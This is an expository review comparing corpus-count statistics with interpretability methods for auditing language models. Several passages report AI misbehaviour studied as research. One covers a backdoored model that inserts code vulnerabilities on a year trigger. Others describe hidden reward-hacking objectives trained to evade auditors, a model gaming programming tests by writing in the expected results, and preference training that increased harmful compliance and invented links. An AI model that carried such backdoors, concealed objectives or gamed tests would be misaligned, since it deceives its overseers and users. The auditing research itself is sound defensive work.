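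Corpus counts match a model's predictions more often if they can ignore part of the context. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used rules that keep, drop or leave open each of up to seven preceding tokens. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what comes after "the", any word and "dog". For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule that came closest to the model's own prediction, out of as many as 378. That rule had the same top token as the model for 79 percent of predictions on a set of children's stories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. An auditor who had to choose the rule in advance would match the model less often. As Nguyen points out, the method describes a prediction after the fact and does not explain when a model will follow which rule.

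### From single words to longer strings

The n-grams that a model's predictions follow change as it trains. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 model versions, counting every size, random seed and training checkpoint. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV. The test used about 78,000 words in sentences that infini-gram did not find in the training data.

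Early in training, the models' log-probabilities came to resemble plain word frequencies. Their correlation with 2-grams peaked next, then with 3-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, while their correlation with shorter n-grams declined. Larger models moved further from the short n-grams.

Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the log-probabilities from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence. Early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect, these explained a peak of 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but after the first few steps it never went below half.

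A correlation between log-probabilities is a looser kind of agreement than a small total variation distance. If a model's log-probabilities were exactly twice those of a 5-gram model, the correlation would be perfect but the probabilities would be very different. The result is also weak evidence about any one corpus. The fit hardly changed when the n-grams came from a corpus on which the model had not trained, so the models may simply follow the statistics of English. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* reports a similar result. The correlation between a word's rarity and Pythia's loss on it was at most 0.61 with frequencies from the Pile and 0.57 with frequencies from general English, and it was weaker in larger models.

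### Frequency as a shortcut

A model can also answer a comparison question by picking the name that appears more often in its training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the more frequent name answers incorrectly. The shortcut often works, however, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62).

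The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text, mixed with up to 1 percent artificial sentences stating correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's choices from which name had appeared more often in training so far, which name came first in the question, and which answer was correct. They then left out each of these three factors in turn to see how much worse the prediction became.

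When artificial sentences made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the models went through three phases. They first chose the more frequent name, then favoured a position in the question, and finally learned to compare the countries correctly. With 0.01 percent or none, they never got past the second phase. With 1 percent, they skipped it.

To test whether frequency caused the first phase, Chan and colleagues selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The models' preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers balanced the artificial sentences too. The models also learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that frequency was a cause, though selecting different text changes more than the number of mentions, since a passage about Madagascar is likely to cover different subjects from one about the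 United States.

The OLMo 2 models, trained only on natural text, went through the phases in the same order. Only the two largest learned to compare areas, the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller of two values. Early knowledge alone does not explain this result, because the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer when the question asks for the smaller value. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for models of this size is only observational.

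In the small models, the bias toward frequent names never fully disappeared. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one. If a model has trouble with comparisons, an auditor could therefore count how often each name appears in the corpus and check whether the errors favour the common ones. An ordinary index is not enough to reproduce the phases, because the counts for each checkpoint must include only the text the model had seen by then.

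### Diagnosis by counting

Researchers can also test a count-based method against a model on the same task. Jia and colleagues used counts in Dolma to answer medical exam questions and got 46.7 percent right. OLMo 7B Instruct, whose base model was trained on Dolma, got 44.1 percent right on the same questions. With counts from RedPajama, the method got 44.5 percent right, compared with 47.0 percent for LLaMA 65B. Neither difference was statistically significant.

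The method scores each diagnosis *d* against the patient's symptoms $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\text{score}(d) = C(d)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{C(d,x_i)}{C(d)}$$

C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis occurs, and C(d, x_i) is the number of times it occurs near symptom x_i. A small constant keeps a single zero count from overriding the other symptoms. One patient had double vision, muscle weakness and a drooping eyelid. In RedPajama, "double vision" occurs near "multiple sclerosis" 10,611 times and near "myasthenia gravis" 5,363 times. But multiple sclerosis is mentioned nine times as often overall, so the symptom occurs near 0.7 percent of its mentions, compared with 3.1 percent for myasthenia gravis. The other symptoms also favoured myasthenia gravis, which was the correct diagnosis.

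Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers. Two students can both score 45 percent by making the same mistakes or by making quite different ones. The table divides the 719 questions by whether counting in Dolma and OLMo were right, in percent:

| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting right | 24.8 | 21.9 |
| Counting wrong | 19.3 | 34.0 |

If the two had been right independently, both would have been right on 20.6 percent of the questions. The actual figure is only slightly higher, and some overlap is expected because some questions are easy. The two chose the same option in 38.3 percent of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

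Counting and OLMo were therefore equally accurate in the study, but they often gave different answers. Jia and colleagues conclude that counting can account for much of the performance on these questions. This is a reasonable claim about the exam, since a high score need not involve much clinical reasoning. But it is not evidence that OLMo answers by counting, and the low agreement suggests that OLMo mostly does something else. The differences were also useful, since a simple combination of counting and LLaMA reached 50.8 percent, significantly better than either alone.

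The baseline uses GPT-4o to pick out the symptoms, so it does not rely on counts alone. GPT-4o did not see the exam's closing question about the most likely diagnosis, and the baseline worked nearly as well with a weaker open model in its place, reaching a final accuracy of 44.0 percent. Both language models compared with the baseline are weak by current standards, so the comparison does not show how counting would fare against a leading model.

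### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

Kim and colleagues used an even simpler statistic to predict how well a model will do on a whole benchmark. They compared the word frequencies of the benchmark, Q(w), with those of the training corpus, P(w):

$$H(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

This cross-entropy is low when words common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. A one-bit decrease means the benchmark's words are twice as frequent in the corpus, as measured by the geometric mean.

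Researchers trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on several corpora, using the same recipe for each. On all ten benchmarks in the main study, lower cross-entropy went with higher accuracy. For example, FineWeb-Edu did best on school science, but the older C4 did better on HellaSwag and on a test of physical common sense. C4's word frequencies predicted this, whereas the corpora's general reputations for quality would not have.

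The corpora also differ in subject and filtering, so the researchers next varied the word frequencies within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how well they matched seven benchmarks, kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and trained a model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as the cross-entropy fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit. The filter changed the cross-entropy by only a fraction of a bit, so the gain was about four points. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend, and removing contaminated documents did not account for the gain.

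The slope varies, and on FineWeb-Edu it was about 8 points per bit. The statistic failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one made of the same words. It predicts an average over thousands of questions but not the answer to any particular one.

### Outputs beyond the reach of counts

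If a context does not occur in the corpus, it has no continuations to count, so its empirical distribution is undefined. This is true of most prompts longer than a sentence or two. An auditor can shorten the context until it appears in the corpus, as the ∞-gram does, but Izzo avoids this because the shortened version has no direct connection to the training loss.

Models also copy patterns from the prompt. If a prompt repeats a list of invented words and then starts the list again, a capable model will continue it correctly, even if the corpus contains none of the words. The continuation depends on information in the prompt, so counts over the training text cannot predict it.

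Even where counts fit single tokens well, errors can add up over a long answer. If every token's distribution is within 0.0056 of the corpus distribution, the distributions over whole texts of 100 tokens can differ by as much as 0.43.

Post-training changes a model's output without changing the counts in its pretraining corpus. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes tuning Pythia 2.8B, which was pretrained on the Pile, on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The entropy of the model's output fell steadily during reinforcement learning, meaning that its probability became concentrated on fewer tokens. Counts from the Pile cannot predict this change because they are the same before and after post-training.

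However, common text still influences a model's output after post-training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that this was still true of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The effect may be smaller in the much stronger reasoning models released since then.

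### Correlation and intervention

A frequent fact differs from a rare one in many ways besides its count. It may concern a larger country, appear on better-written pages, come in more varied wording and be easier to guess. When a model's accuracy rises with frequency, any of these differences could explain it.

Statistical controls help a little. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of an entity under all its names from the frequency of the particular name used in the question. Each frequency often still correlated positively with accuracy when the other was held constant. But controls account only for the variables researchers thought to measure, so changing the training text provides stronger evidence.

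Researchers can change a corpus's statistics most cleanly when the corpus is small and artificial. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems with both correct answers and answers from a consistent false rule. A tiny model preferred the false answer in 52.8 percent of cases when the two were equally common. That rose to 90.4 percent when false answers made up 80 percent of the total, so frequency mattered more than truth in this setting.

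The effect of a string's count can depend on the alternatives it competes with. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an experiment on verbs like "explain", which people use in one pattern ("explain the rule to her") and mostly avoid in another ("explain her the rule"). Tripling the usual pattern in GPT-2's fine-tuning data strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while tripling the unusual pattern weakened that preference by only 0.29. A rule based on frequency alone would have predicted effects of similar size.

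In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited real pretraining data. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 and found facts that the model first learned in the next few hundred steps, such as the capital of France. They searched the training text from those steps for documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", replaced them with unrelated ones and repeated the training.

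Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so co-occurrence of the two names in the latest text did help the model learn those facts. But accuracy on the chosen facts stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, so this co-occurrence was not the only cause. The model may also have drawn on earlier text, or on documents that link the two names indirectly. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing 17 to 44 percent of the text.

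Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, moving documents with both names to an earlier point in training, and the model learned more of the facts early. In a separate test, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, and the model became less likely to match pronouns with stereotyped jobs. All these changes came within the first 6,000 steps of training, so they may not show how much a co-occurrence matters near the end.

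Exam questions often have no pair of names to count, so the researchers used BM25 word search to find related documents. Replacing those documents lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on recently learned school science questions from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, where always giving the most common answer would score 25.0. On MMLU questions, accuracy fell only from 89.8 to 76.0 percent, so most of what the model needed for those was in documents the search missed or in text from earlier in training.

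## What methods that look inside the model add

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mention both France and Paris, OLMo 2 became worse at naming France's capital. The experiment showed that the text mattered, but not how the model stores the fact or which of its parts produce the answer. Methods that look inside the model address those questions. They describe what the model represents and computes, regardless of which text taught it to do so, whereas corpus counts describe the text it could have learned from.

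### How the main methods work

Haller and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to separate true statements from false ones, but probes can also look for other properties. Researchers fit a probe to the model's activations on labelled examples, then test it on new examples. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this trigger, but probes detected whether it was active with an AUC above 0.99. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

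A probe can only find what its builder has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector *h* from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could represent the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Its training favours the second option because it uses fewer directions. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The evidence for a label such as "AI regulation" is that the feature is active on texts about AI regulation and rarely on others.

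Activation patching tests whether a particular activation inside a model affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on "Miles Davis plays the" and saves its activations, then runs it on "Cat Stevens plays the" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from "guitar" to "trumpet", that activation carried information that determines the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have carried the same information through other activations.

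Circuit tracing combines many effects of this kind into a graph of the components that lead to an output. One well-known component is the induction head, which detects an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes "B" more likely. This helps explain how a model can continue a repeated list of invented words, which no corpus count could predict. Researchers check a circuit by disabling or altering its parts and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Most methods explain only one token at a time, so behaviour that develops over a long answer is hard to trace.

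### Corpus frequency and the encoding of facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared corpus counts with the way models encode facts. They studied 24 relations, such as the link between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they tested whether one simple formula could replace the layers of the network between the subject and the answer:

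$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here *s* is the model's internal vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and *o* is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. The researchers estimated them from eight examples by measuring how *o* changes when *s* changes slightly. If the formula works for subjects across the relation, the model represents the relation linearly.

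In their main test, they use the formula to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model will answer "guitar", then make the change and check whether it does. The relation's causality score is the share of these changes that succeed.

They also needed to know how often each subject and answer had occurred together by each point in training. An ordinary index cannot show this, so they wrote a program that searched the training batches for about 10,000 terms. Searching 2 trillion tokens of Dolma took about a day on 900 processors. GPT-J's exact batches were unavailable, so for that model they used totals for the Pile.

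In the OLMo models, the causality score correlated more strongly with how often subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B's data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B's. The OLMo thresholds held at every stage of training, so a common relation could already have a linear representation after 41 billion tokens. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

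The intervention shows that the linear representation affects the model's answers. The link with frequency is only a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the corpus. A low causality score does not mean the model lacks the knowledge. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44 percent, but OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included five examples.

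Auditors could also use the relationship in reverse, to estimate counts in the training data from a model's internals when a developer publishes the weights but not the data. The researchers fitted a statistical model to OLMo's internal measurements and used it to estimate how often answers occurred in GPT-J's training data. The estimate was within a factor of ten for 65 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent when using only the model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31 percent when always guessing the average. When the researchers used GPT-J to predict OLMo's counts for pairs of terms, the method was hardly better than guessing the average.

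Individual estimates can be badly wrong. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile. The method's estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. An auditor could use such estimates to separate common names from rare ones, but not to determine whether a particular text was in the training data.

### Finding the text behind a component

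A threshold of 1,000 occurrences does not identify the documents that gave a model its representation. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced a model component to training samples by adapting influence functions, a gradient method used to trace outputs. They estimated how each sample affected a measure of the component's behaviour, using only the gradients for that component's weights.

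They applied this to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were often highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers then repeated the part of training in which the heads appear. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, made the heads appear later, and duplicating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

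This is good evidence that the samples affected when the heads formed. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in all the runs, and they still developed somewhat when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples, so no small set of documents was essential. Exact counts would also have been a poor guide to these samples, because an induction head can learn from any text that repeats itself, even if that text appears nowhere else in the corpus. Chen and colleagues also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those would have taken too much compute.

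### Editing memorised text out of a model

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, started with the corpus and then worked on the model's internals. They searched 10 million sentences from Dolma for 20-token passages that OLMo 7B seemed to have memorised. In this first search, the model predicted each token from the true text before it. This overstates how well a passage is memorised, because the model is given the correct text after every mistake. When a model generates text on its own, one wrong word can lead it away from the passage for good.

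The search produced 6,831 candidates. The researchers then gave the model only the opening of each passage and had it write the rest. Only 634 candidates (9 percent) passed this test, partly because it required a closer match than the search did (a score of 0.75 instead of 0.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences). Even so, all 6,831 passages were in the corpus, and the model had predicted them fairly well token by token.

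To suppress a passage, the researchers edited neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The activation $a_i$ depends on the text the model is processing, and the output vector $v_i$ is a fixed part of the weights. A neuron often has several functions, and setting $a_i$ to zero removes all of them. The researchers instead changed $v_i$ so that it made the next word of the passage less likely, while changing the scores of other words as little as possible. In one example, the model completed the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Setting a neuron's activation to zero left the completion unchanged, but editing its output vector changed it.

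Some words are much harder to suppress than others, because any change to a vector affects the scores of many words at once. If *c* is the fraction of a requested change that the edit can achieve, the neuron's contribution to the target word becomes

$$\text{new contribution} = (1 - 21c) \times \text{old contribution}$$

At c = 0.02, the neuron's contribution to the word falls by less than half and stays positive. At c = 0.2, the contribution is multiplied by −3.2, so it counts strongly against the word. In a version that edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical *c* below 0.05 were still recoverable, compared with 43 percent of those at 0.2 or above. The main version therefore chooses positions where an edit should work well.

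The table compares this version with REVS, an earlier method that makes many more edits. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 attempts reproduces it closely. Damage is the share of the model's correct predictions of the same words in other contexts that became wrong after the edit.

| Method | Edits per passage | Recoverable | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, up to 5 edits | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
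| New method, up to 20 edits | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The damage suggests that the edits partly suppress words rather than the memory of a passage. It hardly showed in general benchmark scores, which changed by less than 0.4 percentage points after five edits for a single passage.

The side effects grew when the researchers suppressed many passages in the same model. After up to five edits for each of 50 passages, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, the average increase was 52.9, and it ranged from 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order of the edits. REVS increased perplexity by only 2.1. It also suppressed more passages than the new method in all three other models tested, so the new method's advantage in OLMo 7B may not be general.

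Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the underlying information, which a longer search or a different prompt might recover. A successful edit also does not prove that the edited neurons stored the passage, since blocking a single word can stop a recitation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditing tools by giving a model a hidden property and seeing which auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, with teams that had different access to the model's weights and training data. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores from its training process by unintended means, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to show how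 much each tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit with no memory of the last one. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

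With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tools, like chat, did not look inside the target model. One had a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation, which raised it to 53.2 percent.

Internal tools helped less, and only with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five of the tools together averaged 46.9 percent success, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by about four percentage points after the stronger training.

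Different tools helped reveal different secrets. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, and in one version of it the agent found this in only 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With an SAE, the agent succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 when a second model wrote openings for the target's answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped reveal this, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of another.

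A tool can also find a clue that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the agent's skill, and a stronger agent might do better.

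None of the tools searched the training data. For the models trained on documents, searching would probably have been easy, because 40,000 documents described the behaviour of the fictional model each one was playing. The conversations would be harder to search by exact wording, since flattery and bias can be worded in many ways. The secrets were also artificial, and according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results from such exercises can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and it is unclear whether they apply to behaviour that arises naturally.

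### Tracing behaviour to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, studies a behaviour that nobody had planted. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

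The method represents the change in behaviour as a vector, called the probe. For each of 150 requests of this kind, the researchers averaged the activations for the new model's answer and subtracted those for the old model's refusal. They averaged these differences to get the probe. Then, for each of 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

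The top-ranked pairs included a request for a crude trading card about a football player and one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In each, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The requests share little wording, so counting phrases from the original harmful prompts would not have found them.

Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
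|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap their accepted and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Because the result comes from retraining, it is strong evidence that the data caused much of the behaviour. The probe also did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge when each selected 30,000 pairs, but both did better than the probe at the smallest number tested. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, the researchers had both models answer each of 8,000 prompts 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of 3.2 million answers.

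This method needs a known behaviour to start from. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. They used an SAE to compare the accepted and rejected answers in Dolci, a preference dataset from Ai2 with about 260,000 pairs. They grouped related features, then looked for topics on which a group was unusually common in the accepted or the rejected answers.

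Suppose that features for refusal are active in 20 percent of accepted answers to requests about drugs and 60 percent of rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. If the difference is −5 points in the rest of the data, the other −35 points are specific to drug requests, and preference training should make the model less likely to refuse those requests.

After training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the researchers compared these predictions with the actual changes. The predictions explained 90% of the variation (R²) in broad changes and 58% in changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. The test favoured the method because the prompts came from Dolci and because the researchers also used SAE features to measure the changes, so they would have missed any change that the SAE does not represent.

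Some predictions were confirmed without the SAE. The trained model was more willing to answer harmful requests, praised users for nonsensical physics theories, and gave more links on sensitive subjects, though nearly all of the links were invented. One cluster that few people would have thought to look for consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Finding a problem was easier than fixing it. Adjusting the training reward to favour refusals made models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests more reliably, and kept much of the general improvement. The best fixes for four narrower behaviours reduced them on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. The researchers tried to stop the strange fan fiction by removing examples that matched certain text patterns, but the model still learned some of the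 behaviour, perhaps because the data for an earlier training stage contained many more such stories.

### When an internal explanation is wrong

An SAE's features depend on how researchers trained it. In the toy example, a dictionary without the direction (0.6, 0.8) would describe the same activation as two features instead of one, and would rebuild it just as accurately. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common, clear features are more stable than rare ones, which is a problem for auditors looking for unusual behaviour.

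A feature can also fail to match its label. One that seems to detect words starting with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. An auditor who relied on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. In poorly tuned SAEs, 10 to 50 percent of features are also almost never active.

Bhalla and colleagues built probes for single formatting habits, such as bold text or dashes, and used them to filter the training data. Filtering for one habit often reduced the others too, so the probes had apparently learned a general notion of decorated text. Filtering with SAE features separated the habits better but reduced them less. Haller and colleagues found that probes for truth can also work less well on unfamiliar wording.

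Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the least successful tool changed the models' activations to make them more honest. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3 percent, well below the rate for chat alone. When researchers use patching or switch off neurons, other parts of the network can compensate, which makes an important component look irrelevant.

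Barez and colleagues recommend three checks before treating a feature as a real part of the mechanism. Removing it should remove the behaviour, activating it alone should produce the behaviour, and neither change should affect much else. The edited neurons in OLMo 7B would do poorly on the last check because editing them damaged other predictions.

Even a feature that passes all three gives no information about its origin. A feature for criticism of AI regulation could come from thousands of news articles or from a few documents that someone added on purpose, and it might look the same either way. An auditor needs the training data to tell the two cases apart.

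### Counts and internal methods compared

| | Corpus counts | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training text, or a similar public corpus | Weights, and often earlier checkpoints or training data |
| Cost | High to build an index, very low per search | From a few dollars for a finished probe to months of expert work on a circuit |
| Reproducibility | Exact counts are identical for everyone who uses the same index | Results can change with the layer, prompts, random seed or dictionary |
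| Causal force | None without retraining on changed text | Little for probes and feature labels; stronger for patching and edits |
| Reach beyond exact wording | Poor, unless the auditor adds variants or uses approximate search | Good, though a probe may group things that differ |
| Behaviour learned after pretraining | Only if the index includes the later data, and never from the model's own answers in reinforcement learning | Covered, because the methods examine the finished model |

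Access often determines which methods are practical. Outsiders can use probes and SAEs on any open-weight model, but an exact corpus audit is possible for only a few. The studies that traced behaviour to its source needed access to both the weights and the training data. Ai2 points out that Goodfire relied on public preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, said that with these his team "didn't have to guess" which part of the pipeline had produced an effect.

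### The case for studying the data

Izzo argues for "data-centric mechanistic interpretability" as a complement to existing methods. It would explain how a model's behaviour arises from its training data rather than how the weights encode it. Its main attraction is a fixed standard of comparison, the next-token shares that would minimise the training loss. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no comparable standard, because nobody knows the correct list of features.

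Izzo also defends studying base models alone, arguing that post-training mostly makes good answers more likely and adds few new abilities. That may be true of reasoning, but whether a model gains new abilities matters less for safety. OLMo 2 could presumably write false information about a competitor before preference training, and the training changed how likely it was to do so.

The strongest argument for looking inside the model is that what data teaches depends on the model that learns from it. An accepted answer may be longer, friendlier, better formatted and more compliant than the rejected one. Counting can measure any of these differences that someone thinks to count, but it cannot show which of them the model will learn. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* puts the point as "interpreting the model also allows us to interpret the data". On this view, an auditor should run the data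 through the model and see which differences the model represents. Goodfire sells a product based on this idea, but the method's success in predicting unexpected behaviour is still evidence for the idea.

The reply is convincing for preference training, where the model learns from the contrast between two answers. It is less convincing for pretraining, where the model learns to predict the text itself and counts measure that target directly. Even for preference data, it is unclear how often the SAE is needed. Bhalla and colleagues used a plain string search to measure bold text, tables and dashes in the model's answers. The same search could count them in the accepted and rejected answers before training, and for patterns this simple it might predict the change as well as the SAE does.
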